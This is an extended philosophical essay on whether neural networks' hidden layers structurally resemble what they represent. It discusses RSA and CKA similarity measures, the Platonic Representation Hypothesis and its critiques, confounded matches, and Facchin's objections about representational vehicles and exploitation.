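Rotating the whole cloud of patterns, or doubling every distance in it, leaves CKA unchanged. These changes don't affect a correlation of distances either, and neither does adding the same amount to every distance. Both scores can fall if a network stretches long distances more than short ones, even though every item keeps the same neighbours. This is a defect if structural similarity requires only a shared order, but an advantage if it requires the proportions among distances to be preserved, as Moisl wants.

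### Fodor and Lepore's challenge

Comparing distances also offers a reply to an objection to Churchland's state-space semantics, the theory that a pattern gets its content from its position relative to other patterns. In 1992 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that the theory could not explain when two people, or two networks, have the same thought. According to the theory, two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space. But two spaces are the same only if their dimensions stand for the same properties, and Fodor and Lepore thought that explaining when two dimensions stand for the same property raised the original problem again. The problem is especially clear when networks differ in size, because a pattern across three units and a pattern across ten lie in spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

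Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions do not have to match. If content depends on relations among patterns, it is enough to compare those relations by correlating the distances between patterns in one network with the corresponding distances in the other. This is essentially RSA, and Kieval notes that the 2008 paper that proposed RSA to neuroscientists cites Laakso and Cottrell as an inspiration.

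Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on colour-sorting networks of the kind that O'Brien and Opie later trained. They used 627 measured colour samples, which form 196,251 pairs. Every network had to sort the samples into the same five colours, but four groups of networks received them in different forms, like species with different sense organs. One group received the light reflected at 12 wavelengths as 12 numbers. Another received those numbers in binary, as 96 ones and zeros, and a third received a version that spread each number over five units. The fourth group received only the sample's place in the list, as three digits from 001 to 627. Because the list grouped the samples by colour, these numbers still carried some information about colour.

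Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units on each input form. Hidden-layer distances correlated above 0.87 between networks that received the same form, and above 0.8 across the three forms based on wavelengths. The correlations were somewhat lower between the wavelength networks and those that received list numbers.

A second experiment used all 61 wavelengths, and varied the hidden layer from one unit to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The others gave these averages:

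| Distances compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden layers of different sizes, all trained on wavelengths | 0.93 |
| Hidden layers of different sizes, all trained on list numbers | 0.93 |
| Hidden layer and its own input, wavelengths | 0.23 |
| Hidden layer and its own input, list numbers | 0.33 |
| Hidden layers trained on wavelengths and on list numbers | about 0.3 |

The two figures of 0.93 show that networks of different sizes can be compared, despite the complaint that they cannot. Where the figure is only 0.23, distances in the hidden layer have little to do with distances among the spectra, so training must have rearranged the samples, presumably to suit the five labels. This is hard to reconcile with O'Brien and Opie's claim that similarities among the patterns correspond to similarities among the spectra, unless the correspondence is little more than samples of one colour lying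 together.

The two most different "species" matched at only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this is most likely because they trained the networks for less time than in the first experiment. Even so, the claim that different senses lead to the same arrangement rests mainly on three encodings of the same measurements.

Fodor and Lepore objected in 1999 that adding a hidden unit adds a dimension of meaning, so networks of different sizes still could not share contents. They also argued that nobody can speak of similar contents without an account of identical ones. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) rejects the first objection because he thinks contents belong to clusters, which are groups of neighbouring patterns that the network treats alike. A layer of three units can sort samples into the same clusters as a layer of ten. Shea accepts that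 similarity presupposes the possibility of identity but doesn't see this as a problem, since a perfect similarity score would count as identity even if real networks hardly ever achieve it.

Shea also points out that a low score does not prove that two networks' contents differ, because their clusters might have the same contents in different arrangements. A high score indicates shared contents only if both networks have learned to give the same answers to the same samples. This condition is needed because, as Newman's objection implies, the correlation would be just as high for a network that sorted something else with the same pattern of distances. We can say that the matching clusters in two of these networks both concern colour because we know that Laakso and Cottrell trained both on colour samples.

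### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's theory of Ideas. It holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they were trained on different kinds of data for different purposes.

Striking evidence comes from comparing vision models given images with language models given the captions of those images. The main measure counts shared neighbours. For each image, researchers list the ten other images whose patterns are closest to its own in the vision model, and the ten other captions whose patterns are closest to its caption's in the language model. They then count how many of the listed images have their captions on the second list. Huh and colleagues found that this overlap grew as models became more capable. If an image model and a text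 model both place a photograph of a harbour near the same other scenes, an obvious explanation is that both models reflect similarities among the scenes themselves.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons why similarity scores can rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. One is width, because patterns of pure noise match somewhat by chance, and the chance level of CKA grows roughly in proportion to the number of units divided by the number of items. The other is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each offer 900 comparisons, and the highest of 900 chance scores is likely to be higher than the highest of 100.

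To correct for this, they shuffle the captions, pairing each image with another image's caption, and repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. The score that only about 5% of shuffled runs exceed becomes the new zero. If that threshold is τ, a raw score *s* becomes (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ. For example, with a threshold of 0.4, a raw CKA of 0.5 becomes 0.17.

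Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the calibrated scores no longer increased systematically with model size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The chance level for shared neighbours is about 1% (10 neighbours out of 1,023 candidates), however wide the networks are. But a version of CKA sensitive to short distances showed no alignment after the correction. So as the language models became more capable, their items' neighbours increasingly matched those in the vision models, but the distances between neighbours did not. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

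Shi and colleagues argue that the question of wider agreement is still open, because the correction for choosing the best layer can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from the features of single models, without comparing any two. When they fixed the layer in advance, halfway through the network or at its end, the corrected trend in CKA kept its original direction.

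They are similarly sceptical of a study that found shared neighbours became much rarer in larger sets of items, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Ten neighbours out of 1,000 items are the nearest 1%, but ten out of 100,000 are the nearest 0.01%, so the test is much finer in the larger set. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the size of the set, the overlap stayed nearly stable.

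*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that local and global scores differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Shared neighbours concern which items are near each other, while CKA also depends on lengths. The paper therefore looks for a global measure that ignores lengths. It compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items, and finds convergence there too. But such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared, so the global measure mostly repeats the local one.

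*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.612 between trained language models and 0.864 between models with random weights. Random weights may preserve many of the relations among inputs, in which case untrained models would resemble one another because they all preserve the structure of the same text. Among the trained models, similarity was greatest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. These results are a serious objection to treating a high CKA between two language models as a sign of shared understanding. They cast less doubt on the agreement between vision and language models, whose inputs look nothing alike.

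That agreement is the best evidence for the hypothesis, and the surviving overlap in neighbours probably comes partly from the scenes in the photographs. But it could also reflect how people describe the world. Captions record what people thought worth mentioning, and CLIP, one of the vision families in these tests, learned from images paired with text. Landau and Keren point out that Huh and colleagues connect their hypothesis with convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal the structure of the world. Landau and Keren argue that the measured alignment is equally compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

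Two networks can match each other without matching the world, just as two atlases copied from the same faulty survey agree but are both wrong. Comparing a network with the world indirectly, through a second network, does not help much either. If the distances in network A correlate at 0.7 with those in network B, and B's correlate at 0.7 with the real distances, A's correlation with the real distances could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 1. To find out whether a network matches the world, researchers have to compare it directly with measurements of the world, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with latitude and longitude.

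### Matches that depend on a confound

A direct comparison can also find a match between systems that work differently. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) begins with two artificial systems. In one, similarity depends on the straight-line distance between inputs, and in the other on the angle. The two gave highly correlated results on an invented set of birds and bicycles, because items that were close together also lay in similar directions. The correlation was low on an invented set of dogs and aeroplanes, although the formulas were the same. The RSA score from the first set alone would have suggested that the systems worked alike.

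Dujmović and colleagues then showed the same thing in trained networks. They started with VGG-16, a standard image classifier, trained on ordinary photographs in ten categories such as dogs, ships and aeroplanes, and measured the distances between the categories in its activation space. Next they assigned each category a position in the image, chosen so that the distances between positions correlated with the distances between categories. They added one pixel to every training photograph, at its category's position, and trained a second VGG-16 on the results. They also trained two more networks on photographs with added pixels. For one, the distances between pixel positions were unrelated to the first network's category distances, and for the other they were negatively correlated with them.

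All three networks trained on marked photographs learned to rely on the pixel. They classified marked test photographs perfectly but did little better than chance (10%) on unmarked ones. The first network performed equally well on both. On marked photographs, the RSA score between the first and second networks was near its ceiling, about as high as between two normally trained networks, even though the first responded to what the photographs showed and the second to the position of the pixel. The scores were much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated or negatively correlated, and all three scores were low on unmarked photographs.

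In a third study, Dujmović and colleagues replaced the first network with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. They put small patches on the images the monkeys had seen, positioned so that the distances between patches matched the distances between the recordings. A network that relied entirely on the patches matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained on natural images did.

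Experimenters had to arrange these coincidences, but Dujmović and colleagues argue that similar ones could arise in ordinary data because natural categories come in hierarchies. Dogs and cats are more like each other than like ships in shape, colour and texture, so networks that rely on quite different features can end up with similar distances without planted pixels. In another simulation, they placed the pixels according to such a hierarchy, with those for animate things in one part of the image and those for inanimate things in another. They concluded that misleading scores are plausible with the image sets that researchers routinely use.

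The second network's distances did match those of a network that recognises dogs and ships, so the RSA result was correct. But it does not follow that both networks were responding to the same features of the photographs. This is a more serious problem for the argument from structural similarity than a faulty measurement would be, because the argument's first premise can be true even if the network does not respond to the dogs at all.

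### Features with unequal shares of the variance

The methods can also make a network seem to have learned less than it has. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two independent facts about a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy fact was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether four other inputs added up to an odd number. Each fact had its own output, and the networks learned to get both perfectly right on lists that were not in the training data.

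The network needs both facts and uses each to produce one answer, but the easy fact accounts for much more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Lampinen and colleagues measured this by predicting the layer's activations from each fact and calculating how much of the total variance it explained. According to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy fact explained over 50% and the hard one around 5%. With those shares, changing the easy fact moves the average pattern about three times as far as changing the hard one. A plot of the two directions in which the patterns vary most shows two neat clusters, one for each value of the easy fact, and almost no sign of the hard one.

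The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. Lampinen and colleagues narrowed it, but did not close it, by training on the hard fact before the easy one. It also arises because hard features can be computed in more ways. To check whether exactly one of two inputs is on, a network could test for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both tests give the right answer but produce different intermediate patterns. When the researchers trained on the hard fact first and also counted traces of every combination of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. The network had been encoding components of the hard fact that a search for the fact itself would miss. Similar biases appeared in other kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind most language models, although details of the task and training could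 change or even reverse them.

As a result, RSA can be misleading. A network that had learned both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard tasks looked less like one another than like networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs, even though the networks trained on easier tasks could not do the hard ones. Lampinen and colleagues also discuss an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The calculation is orderly, but the stored values look random to anyone without the key.

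So for geography, a low RSA score is weak evidence that a layer lacks a map. The map might account for little of the variance and still guide every answer about geographic directions. A probe could find it, but the claim of structural similarity would then apply to a few directions in activation space, not to the distances between full activation patterns.

### Baselines, control tasks and controlled mappings

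Since a probe can pick up such small traces, its accuracy needs a baseline. The simplest is an untrained copy of the network. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, a linear probe read the easy fact from the last hidden layer of a network with random weights at least 98% of the time, because the fact was already present in the input and the random weights had not destroyed it. A score of 98% on the trained network would therefore not have been evidence of learning. For a language model, the vectors that enter the first layer are also worth probing. If a probe can read a property equally well there, the layers above did not make it readable.

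Control tasks check how much of a probe's success comes from its own learning. Suppose each city appears in a hundred sentences, some used to fit the probe and others to test it. A researcher assigns every city a random number and trains a probe to predict it. Because the numbers are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising which one goes with each city. If it predicts them almost as well as it predicts latitudes, its success with latitude is little evidence of how the layer arranges cities. Leaving whole cities out of the fitting is a stricter test, since memorised answers don't help with a new city. Leaving out whole countries is stricter still. A probe that has learned only that Portuguese-looking names go with a certain latitude might do well on an unfamiliar Portuguese town, but it couldn't have learned that shortcut if all Portuguese cities had been left out.

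RSA and CKA need a similar control. Shuffling the items shows what scores chance would produce, if the researcher repeats every choice made in the real analysis for each shuffle, including the choice of layer. Three cities have only six possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million.

Dujmović and colleagues' experiments suggest the further precaution of choosing items for which rival explanations predict different distances between activation patterns. Lisbon is about 600 km from Rabat and more than 7,000 km from Brasília, but it shares a language with Brasília. If the patterns for many such cities follow geographical distance and not language, the layer's arrangement cannot be mirroring shared language. Removing the telltale pixel from the photographs separated the rival explanations in the same way.

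Suppose a layer passes all these tests. The distances between its activation patterns match those between several hundred cities far better than shuffled pairings do, and better than the distances in an untrained copy. The match also holds for cities not used to choose the layer or the measure, and when geography and language conflict. The first premise is then true of that layer, for those cities and that measure of distance, and training produced the match. The tests also rule out some rival domains, but no choice of cities can rule out a rival whose distances always agree with the geographical ones. Sufficiently informative text about the cities could be such a rival.

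## What in the network bears the similarity

The argument's second premise requires something physical in the network to have the structure, as a sheet of paper does when its dots are arranged like towns. A correlation between two sets of distances is a fact about numbers, so it doesn't by itself meet this requirement. The candidates in a hidden layer include the activation space, a single activation pattern, a collection of patterns, the units and the weights. Facchin has objected to each.

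### Activation spaces and physical states

Facchin (2021), in *Are Generative Models Structural Representations?*, examines generative models, which predict a system's sensory input from hypotheses about its causes. One defence of the view that such models are structural representations appeals to Churchland's idea that a hidden layer's activation space resembles the domain the network has learned. Facchin accepts that the resemblance exists, but argues that the wrong thing has it:

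1. A representational vehicle is a concrete particular, which occurs in the system and can affect what happens there.
2. An activation space is a mathematical space that researchers use to explain a network's behaviour.
3. The space is therefore not a vehicle, and its resemblance to a domain does not show that any vehicle resembles that domain.

For the layer with patterns for West, Middle and East, the activation space is a plane with three points on it. This plane isn't in the chip, which contains circuits that hold the values 0.3 and 0.2 when the network receives the name "Middle". The table of distances in RSA isn't there either, since researchers calculate it afterwards. *Neural Representations Unobserved* grants that such tables can stand in for facts about the patterns, but adds that a match may come from the processing instead. For example, a brain might respond similarly to a smiling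 face and a puppy because the person is judging both to be nice, not because it represents them as alike.

O'Brien and Opie agree that theorists use the space to describe a network, but they hold that its distances reflect physical relations among the patterns. This is plausible for a brain, where higher activity means faster firing. It is less straightforward for a digital chip, which stores each number as a string of bits. In the usual 32-bit format, 0.5 and 1 differ in a single bit, while 0.5 and the next smaller number, about 0.49999997, differ in 25. So two nearly equal activations can be very different physical states. They are close because of how the chip computes with them. That is still a physical relation, but it concerns what the states do, and nobody could find it by comparing the stored bits alone.

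### A layer with one pattern at a time

Suppose the vehicle is not the space but the physical patterns themselves, taken together. *Neural Representations Unobserved* objects that they don't occur together:

1. The parts that make up a physical thing at some moment must all exist at that moment.
2. A brain region, or a layer that receives one name at a time, has only one pattern at a time. The pattern for West has gone before the pattern for Middle appears.
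3. The patterns therefore cannot be parts of a single vehicle.

That leaves the individual pattern, which is concrete and does affect the next layer. But the pattern (0.3, 0.2) has only two parts, the activations of the two units, and the relation between them doesn't mirror anything about where Middle lies. As Facchin points out, an element of a structure need not itself resemble the thing it corresponds to, just as the dot for Porto on a map doesn't look like Porto.

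Some single patterns have a suitable structure. Many image networks have layers whose units form a grid, with each unit responding to one patch of the picture. A single pattern in such a layer can mirror where the edges in the picture are, so it is a reasonable candidate for a map of the picture. But people who find colours or cities in a hidden layer are claiming a different kind of resemblance, which involves many patterns.

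The timing objection seems too strong as a general rule about vehicles. If someone gives directions as "the church, the bridge, the mill", the words follow the order of the landmarks along the road. The words never exist at the same time, yet it is natural to count the directions as one representation that shares the route's structure. Facchin acknowledges that the objection also excludes inner simulations, because their stages follow one another, though many philosophers regard them as good examples of structural representations. Some philosophers argue that a thing can have parts at different times. Facchin is sceptical of their accounts but does not argue against them in detail.

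Still, a speaker says the words of the directions together, in a fixed order, for one purpose. Llama-2 might produce its patterns for Lisbon and Porto weeks apart, in either order, with millions of unrelated patterns in between. If a vehicle can have parts that occur at different times, something has to unite those parts, and coming from the same layer is probably not enough to unite them.

### Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics

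In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin argues that philosophers use "structural representation" for four different things, and that some of their disagreements come from confusing them.

| Kind | What mirrors the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural map | The parts of a single vehicle | A map of Europe |
| Structural simulation | The steps of a computation | A program that keeps track of a shop's stock by subtracting what the shop sells |
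| Structural space | The range of states an indicator can be in | The possible heights of a thermometer's column, which have the same order as the temperatures |
| Structural dynamics | The order and timing of an indicator's actual states | A garage door's infrared sensor, which switches on and off as things come and go |

Only a structural map requires an individual vehicle to resemble its target. Facchin counts the hidden layers of simple three-layer classifiers, such as the colour networks, as structural spaces. A classifier isn't a simulation, because it turns an input into a label through steps that don't mirror any process in the world. Some other networks may be simulations. For example, a network that turned a speed in metres per second into the distance covered in a minute would have to multiply by 60, which would mirror how the two quantities are related outside the network.

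Hidden layers also satisfy the definition of structural dynamics, but too easily to be of interest here. If an image network receives a picture of a dog, then a ship, then another dog, its patterns will occur in the same order, even if the patterns for the two dogs are as far apart as possible. The claim about geography in Llama-2 concerns the distances between patterns, regardless of when they occur, so it is a claim about a structural space.

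This classification affects what the similarity can establish. Facchin reads accounts of structural maps as answering the status question, but the literature on structural spaces as mainly answering the content question. If Llama-2's patterns form a structural space, that may explain why one of them represents Lisbon rather than Porto, assuming they represent cities at all. It doesn't follow that they represent anything. The comparison with a driver's road map, on which Gładziejewski based his four conditions, can't simply be applied to a hidden layer.

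### Shea's collections

Shea's definition of structural representation does not require a single vehicle. In his 2018 book, quoted in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, he defines it as a collection of representations in which a relation among the vehicles represents a relation among the things they represent. Each activation pattern can then be a separate vehicle, and the closeness of the patterns for West and Middle can represent the closeness of the two cities, even if the patterns do not occur together.

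Facchin rejects this move for two reasons. First, it gets the order of explanation wrong. The dot for Porto represents Porto only because it belongs to a map, so a map can't be a collection of things that represent independently of it. This is a stricter view than Facchin took in 2021, when *Are Generative Models Structural Representations?* called it unproblematic for a vehicle to have other vehicles as parts, as a sentence has words. Second, a collection of patterns from different times is just a set. Sets are abstract, and the parts of a mechanism have to be concrete.

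The point about sets is less damaging than it looks, because relations among patterns can matter to a mechanism even if no single vehicle contains all the patterns. A traffic light never shows red and green at once, so no physical state of the light has both as parts. The difference between them still matters, because drivers are ready to respond to each differently. In a network, the weights after the hidden layer could have the same role as the drivers. They exist the whole time and can produce similar outputs for nearby patterns and different outputs for distant ones.

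Facchin also concedes in both papers that the similarity between a whole activation space and a domain might fix the content of each individual pattern. The appendix to *Neural Representations Unobserved* calls such patterns "carriers of structural contents". The pattern for Middle would represent Middle because of its place among the other patterns, much as "Tuesday" gets its meaning from its place among the days of the week, whatever the word looks like.

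Some philosophers of neuroscience like structural representations because the vehicle's physical shape is supposed to carry its content, so that content can help cause behaviour. Facchin argues that this advantage disappears if a pattern's content comes from its place in a set, because the pattern's own shape could then be almost anything.

The concession is nearly enough for the argument about hidden layers, though. The argument's conclusion, that a network represents something at least partly by sharing its structure, would be true if each pattern were a representation and the shared structure determined what it represented. Facchin would not call the individual patterns structural representations in Gładziejewski's sense, but that is partly a disagreement about a label. The more serious problem is that we would need some reason other than the shared structure to count the patterns as representations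 at all.

Facchin (2021) doubts that neural networks always contain representational vehicles. *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing*, a doctoral dissertation, examines a small neural network that controls a simple robot. The robot copes well with its surroundings, but Facchin argues that neither the activation patterns, nor the connections, nor the network as a whole are representational vehicles of any kind. Facchin's criteria for a vehicle include having distal and determinate content, so the conclusion doesn't depend only on whether something in the network resembles a target.

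### Units and mixed coding

The units of a layer all exist at once, so the timing objection does not apply to them. If each unit stood for one thing, and relations among the units mirrored relations among those things, the whole layer could be a vehicle in the strict sense.

The usual objection is that units respond to too many things. *Neural Representations Unobserved* makes this point about the brain. Neurons in the visual area MT, known for responding to the direction of motion, also respond to an object's speed, size and position on the retina. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus, known for firing at particular locations, also respond to smells and touch. If each neuron stood for something the way a dot on a map stands for a place, most neurons would stand for several things at once.

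In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) raises a similar objection about artificial networks. Duede asks whether researchers can pair the parts of a network with parts of whatever it models, as they can with the terms of a simple regression equation. Many writers say networks have distributed representations, which on a strong reading means that every unit helps to represent every content. Duede compares this to a Fourier transform, which rewrites a curve as a sum of waves, so altering the curve at one place alters the whole transform. In a fully distributed network, changing a single weight would change what the units contribute to everything, and adding one training example or retraining would change many weights. Duede concludes that we have no good reason to expect a unit to have a definite content of its own.

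Duede holds that a trained network's input and output layers clearly represent, because people have assigned their values to quantities such as height or weight. But Duede considers the network as a whole to be at best a highly idealised model, like the models physicists have used that treat a flowing liquid as points moving around a grid in discrete steps. These fluid models can reproduce the large-scale flow, but their grids do not describe the liquid's parts.

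This is a strong objection to reading content off individual units, but it does little to undermine claims about the distances between activation patterns. Rotating the axes of an activation space turns every unit into a mixture of the old ones and leaves every distance unchanged. Retraining may change what single units represent, but it is less of a problem for claims about distances, since the NETtalk networks and Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks developed similar arrangements of patterns from different weights.

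Some hidden units, which researchers usually call neurons, respond to one recognisable thing, while others respond to several unrelated things. In one image network, the same neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes research from 2022 in which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis about what activated a neuron in only 35% of cases. Changing the network's nonlinearity raised this to 60%, though it may have made some other features harder to find. If many of those hypotheses are right, some neurons have a more definite role than Duede's strong reading allows.

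Even neurons with definite functions may not map one-to-one onto things in the world, because a single neuron may respond to many things. A neuron that responded to Iberian place names would be easy to understand, but it would not distinguish Lisbon from Porto.

Even a layer in which each neuron stood for exactly one city would be a map only if some relation among the neurons mirrored a relation among the cities. The neurons' order can't be that relation, because an engineer can renumber the neurons, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. The patterns that Gurnee and Tegmark probed also come from a running total to which the neurons in each layer add, not from the neurons' own activations. An entry in that total need not stand for one thing even if every neuron does.

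### Weights

O'Brien and Opie looked for a more permanent resemblance in the weights, which also exist at the same time. They trained 20 networks on the colour task to nearly 100% accuracy and compared the weights into the hidden layers of every pair. The 190 correlations were scattered around zero. Since the networks' weights had so little in common, O'Brien and Opie thought it unlikely that any simple relation linked them all to the colours. They therefore examined the weights into each hidden unit separately, and there they found the resemblances to the average red, green and blue spectra.

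This resemblance affects processing because a hidden unit's weighted sum tends to be high when the input has the same shape as the weights. Suppose there are only three wavelengths, short, medium and long, and the weights into one unit are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. A reddish card that reflects 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.77, while a bluish card that reflects 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.08 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.21. The unit responds to reds because its weights have the same shape as a typical red's reflectance. On O'Brien and Opie's view, the network therefore resembles its task in two ways, through activation patterns that occur at different times and through weights that are all present together.

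Facchin replies that weights in general cannot bear a structural similarity because they store many things at once. If a network learns to recognise dogs and later learns to recognise ships, training adjusts the same weights for both. Each weight then corresponds to several targets, which breaks the one-to-one mapping.

Facchin argues that dropping the requirement of a one-to-one mapping would make contents indeterminate. Suppose a vehicle represents three cities, West, Middle and East, using one part for West and another for both Middle and East, and a relation between the parts represents "lies west of". The vehicle is then correct if West lies west of either Middle or East, so its content is disjunctive and the disjunction problem returns. Using several parts of the vehicle for one city does not cause this problem.

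The activation patterns could bear the similarity without the weights. Facchin argues that the weights can't be left out, because training makes a network represent more accurately by changing them. If accuracy consists in resemblance, the argument goes, the weights must be part of what resembles the target. This does not follow. The weights could improve the patterns without being part of the structure that the patterns form, just as adjusting a printing press can make its maps more accurate although the press is not part of the map.

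Facchin's objection about storing many things also doesn't clearly apply to O'Brien and Opie's example. Each of the 61 weights into the "red" unit corresponds to the reflectance of the average red at one wavelength, so the mapping is one-to-one. But the example is unusually convenient because it has three colours and three hidden units, and its weights connect directly to the wavelength inputs. With all five colours, three sets of weights could not match five average spectra one-to-one. In a deeper layer, the weights connect to other hidden units, so each weight may have no obvious quantity to match.

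Even if a neuron has a single function, its incoming weights could still be storing many things at once. The neuron can have thousands of these weights, and each affects it whenever the unit at the other end is active, whatever the text is about.

One set of weights in a language model avoids both the timing problem and the mixing problem. The model stores a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and looks up the list when the token appears in the input. All the lists exist at once, and each belongs to one token. The fixed word vectors in which Barenholtz found geography have the same form. At least for cities whose names are single tokens, such a table is more like a paper map than a layer's passing activation patterns are. This makes it harder to use the vehicle to show that a network has worked out where places are, because the clearest candidate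 exists before any hidden layer has processed anything, and fixed word vectors record only how people use the words.

### Many patterns in one layer

Llama-2 is a transformer, so each of its layers has a separate activation pattern for every token in the text. When it reads a prompt, it normally computes a layer's patterns for all the tokens together. If the prompt is "Lisbon, Porto, Madrid", the layer has patterns for all three cities at the same time. Facchin aimed the timing objection at brain regions and didn't extend it to transformers. Applied to this prompt, the objection as stated fails, because the patterns are concrete, they coexist, and later steps can compare them. If the distances among the patterns matched those among the cities, the three patterns together could be a structural map.

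Gurnee and Tegmark's result does not show that such sketches exist, because they ran the place names through the model separately. In a language model like Llama-2, the pattern for a token depends on the tokens before it, so the pattern for Madrid after "Lisbon, Porto" differs from the pattern for Madrid alone. Researchers would have to measure the distances among the patterns for cities named in the same prompt. Even if those distances closely matched the geographic ones, the match would cover only the places in the prompt, not the thousands that Gurnee and Tegmark tested.

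Existing at the same time may not be what matters most. A server often runs prompts from many users through a layer at once. A pattern for Lisbon from one conversation and a pattern for Porto from another may then coexist on the same chip, but neither affects the other, and it would be strange to call them parts of one map. Conversely, an engineer could make a transformer recalculate each earlier pattern whenever a later step needed it, and then delete it. The patterns for a long prompt would then never all exist together, and the transformer would be extremely slow, but its answers would be the same.

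Facchin could reply that the two runs involve different vehicles, since vehicles are physical and the physical events differ. But it would be odd if the ordinary run contained a map of Portugal and Spain and the slow run did not, when both made the same comparisons and gave the same answers. A better reason to treat the patterns for Lisbon and Porto as parts of one structure would be that the network's next step depends on how those patterns are related.

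## Whether the network uses the structure

A layer's activation patterns could be arranged like Lisbon, Porto and Madrid even if later processing ignored the arrangement. The argument's third premise therefore requires the network to exploit the similarity. Williams, drawing on Shea, divides exploitation into two conditions. The first, causal sensitivity, requires later processing to respond to the relation among the patterns that mirrors the target. The second, success relevance, requires the network's performance to depend on how closely that relation matches the target.

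### Causal sensitivity and success relevance

Shea gives an example of a structure that fails the sensitivity condition. Suppose that neurons differ slightly in colour. We could then pair a person's neurons with nearby objects so that "redder than" among the neurons mirrored "heavier than" among the objects. Nothing in the brain takes differences in hue as input, so the hues do not represent the weights, however good the match is. A hidden layer's structure can fail the condition in the same way, because researchers can calculate many relations among its patterns that do not affect the network's processing.

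Williams illustrates success relevance with a frog. By chance, the distances among the activation patterns in its brain mirror the distances among asteroids in a faraway galaxy. The brain may well respond to the distances among its patterns, and the frog may catch flies because it does. But the asteroids don't help explain the frog's success, because if they moved, the match would disappear and the frog would hunt as well as before.

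Success relevance helps answer Newman's objection that a structure matches countless unrelated things, since most of those things have no bearing on whether the system succeeds. But it may not rule out that a language model's activations represent text statistics rather than the cities, since text statistics could also explain the model's success.

Place cells in the rat's hippocampus may satisfy both conditions. Cells for adjacent places tend to have strong excitatory connections, so connection strength mirrors how close the places are. In several models of route planning, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal while the network is "offline", meaning disconnected from the rat's current surroundings. If those models are right, the brain responds to the connections, and a rat whose connections matched a maze badly would choose worse routes.

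A structure can closely match its targets without being the one a system uses. Some researchers look for the neural basis of colour experience by searching the brain for the structure that best fits people's judgements of which colours are similar. In *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, Paßler and Doerig (2024) object that the best-fitting structure may have no influence on those judgements. Similarly, someone who probes every layer of a network and picks the one with the highest similarity score may pick a structure the network does not use.

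### Changing a pattern and changing a relation

In an intervention, researchers alter an activation pattern partway through the network's calculation and see whether the output changes. This can show that the output depends on the pattern, but a network could depend on every one of its patterns without using the relations between them.

Two networks could both have the patterns (0.1, 0.2), (0.3, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.3) for the three cities on a straight road, but use them differently. The first works out which of two cities is nearer to a third by comparing their patterns. The second has later layers that act as a lookup table, with a stored answer for each combination. If an experimenter replaces Middle's pattern with East's, both networks will answer as though the question had been about East, even though the lookup network doesn't use the distances between patterns and would do equally well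 with any three distinct codes.

Two other interventions could distinguish a network that compares distances from one that uses a lookup table. In the first, the experimenter asks whether Middle is nearer to West or to East while gradually moving Middle's pattern from (0.3, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.2), where it is 0.6 from West's pattern and 0.22 from East's. A network that compares distances should switch its answer when unit 1 passes about 0.51, where the two distances are equal. We have no reason to expect a lookup network to switch there. In the second, the experimenter adds 0.1 to unit 1 in all three patterns. This leaves every distance unchanged, so the network that compares distances should give the same answer, while the lookup network might fail because none of the new patterns is in its table.

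Williams criticises existing work on these grounds. Kevin Meng and colleagues traced the effects of altering particular activations in a language model, and treated the activations that mattered as vehicles of content. They did not explore whether relations between activations mattered, and a claim about structural similarity needs evidence that they do.

### Harding's criteria

An intervention can also disturb something other than what the experimenter intended. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, deals with this problem by turning three widely accepted philosophical conditions on representation into tests. The tests are for whether a network performing a particular task represents a property of its input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

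| Criterion | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The layer's activation patterns carry information about the property | A probe can read the property from patterns that researchers did not use to fit it |
| Use | The network uses this information to perform the task | Removing the information, and nothing else, makes the output worse |
| Misrepresentation | A pattern could be wrong about the property | Correcting a pattern that is wrong makes the output better |

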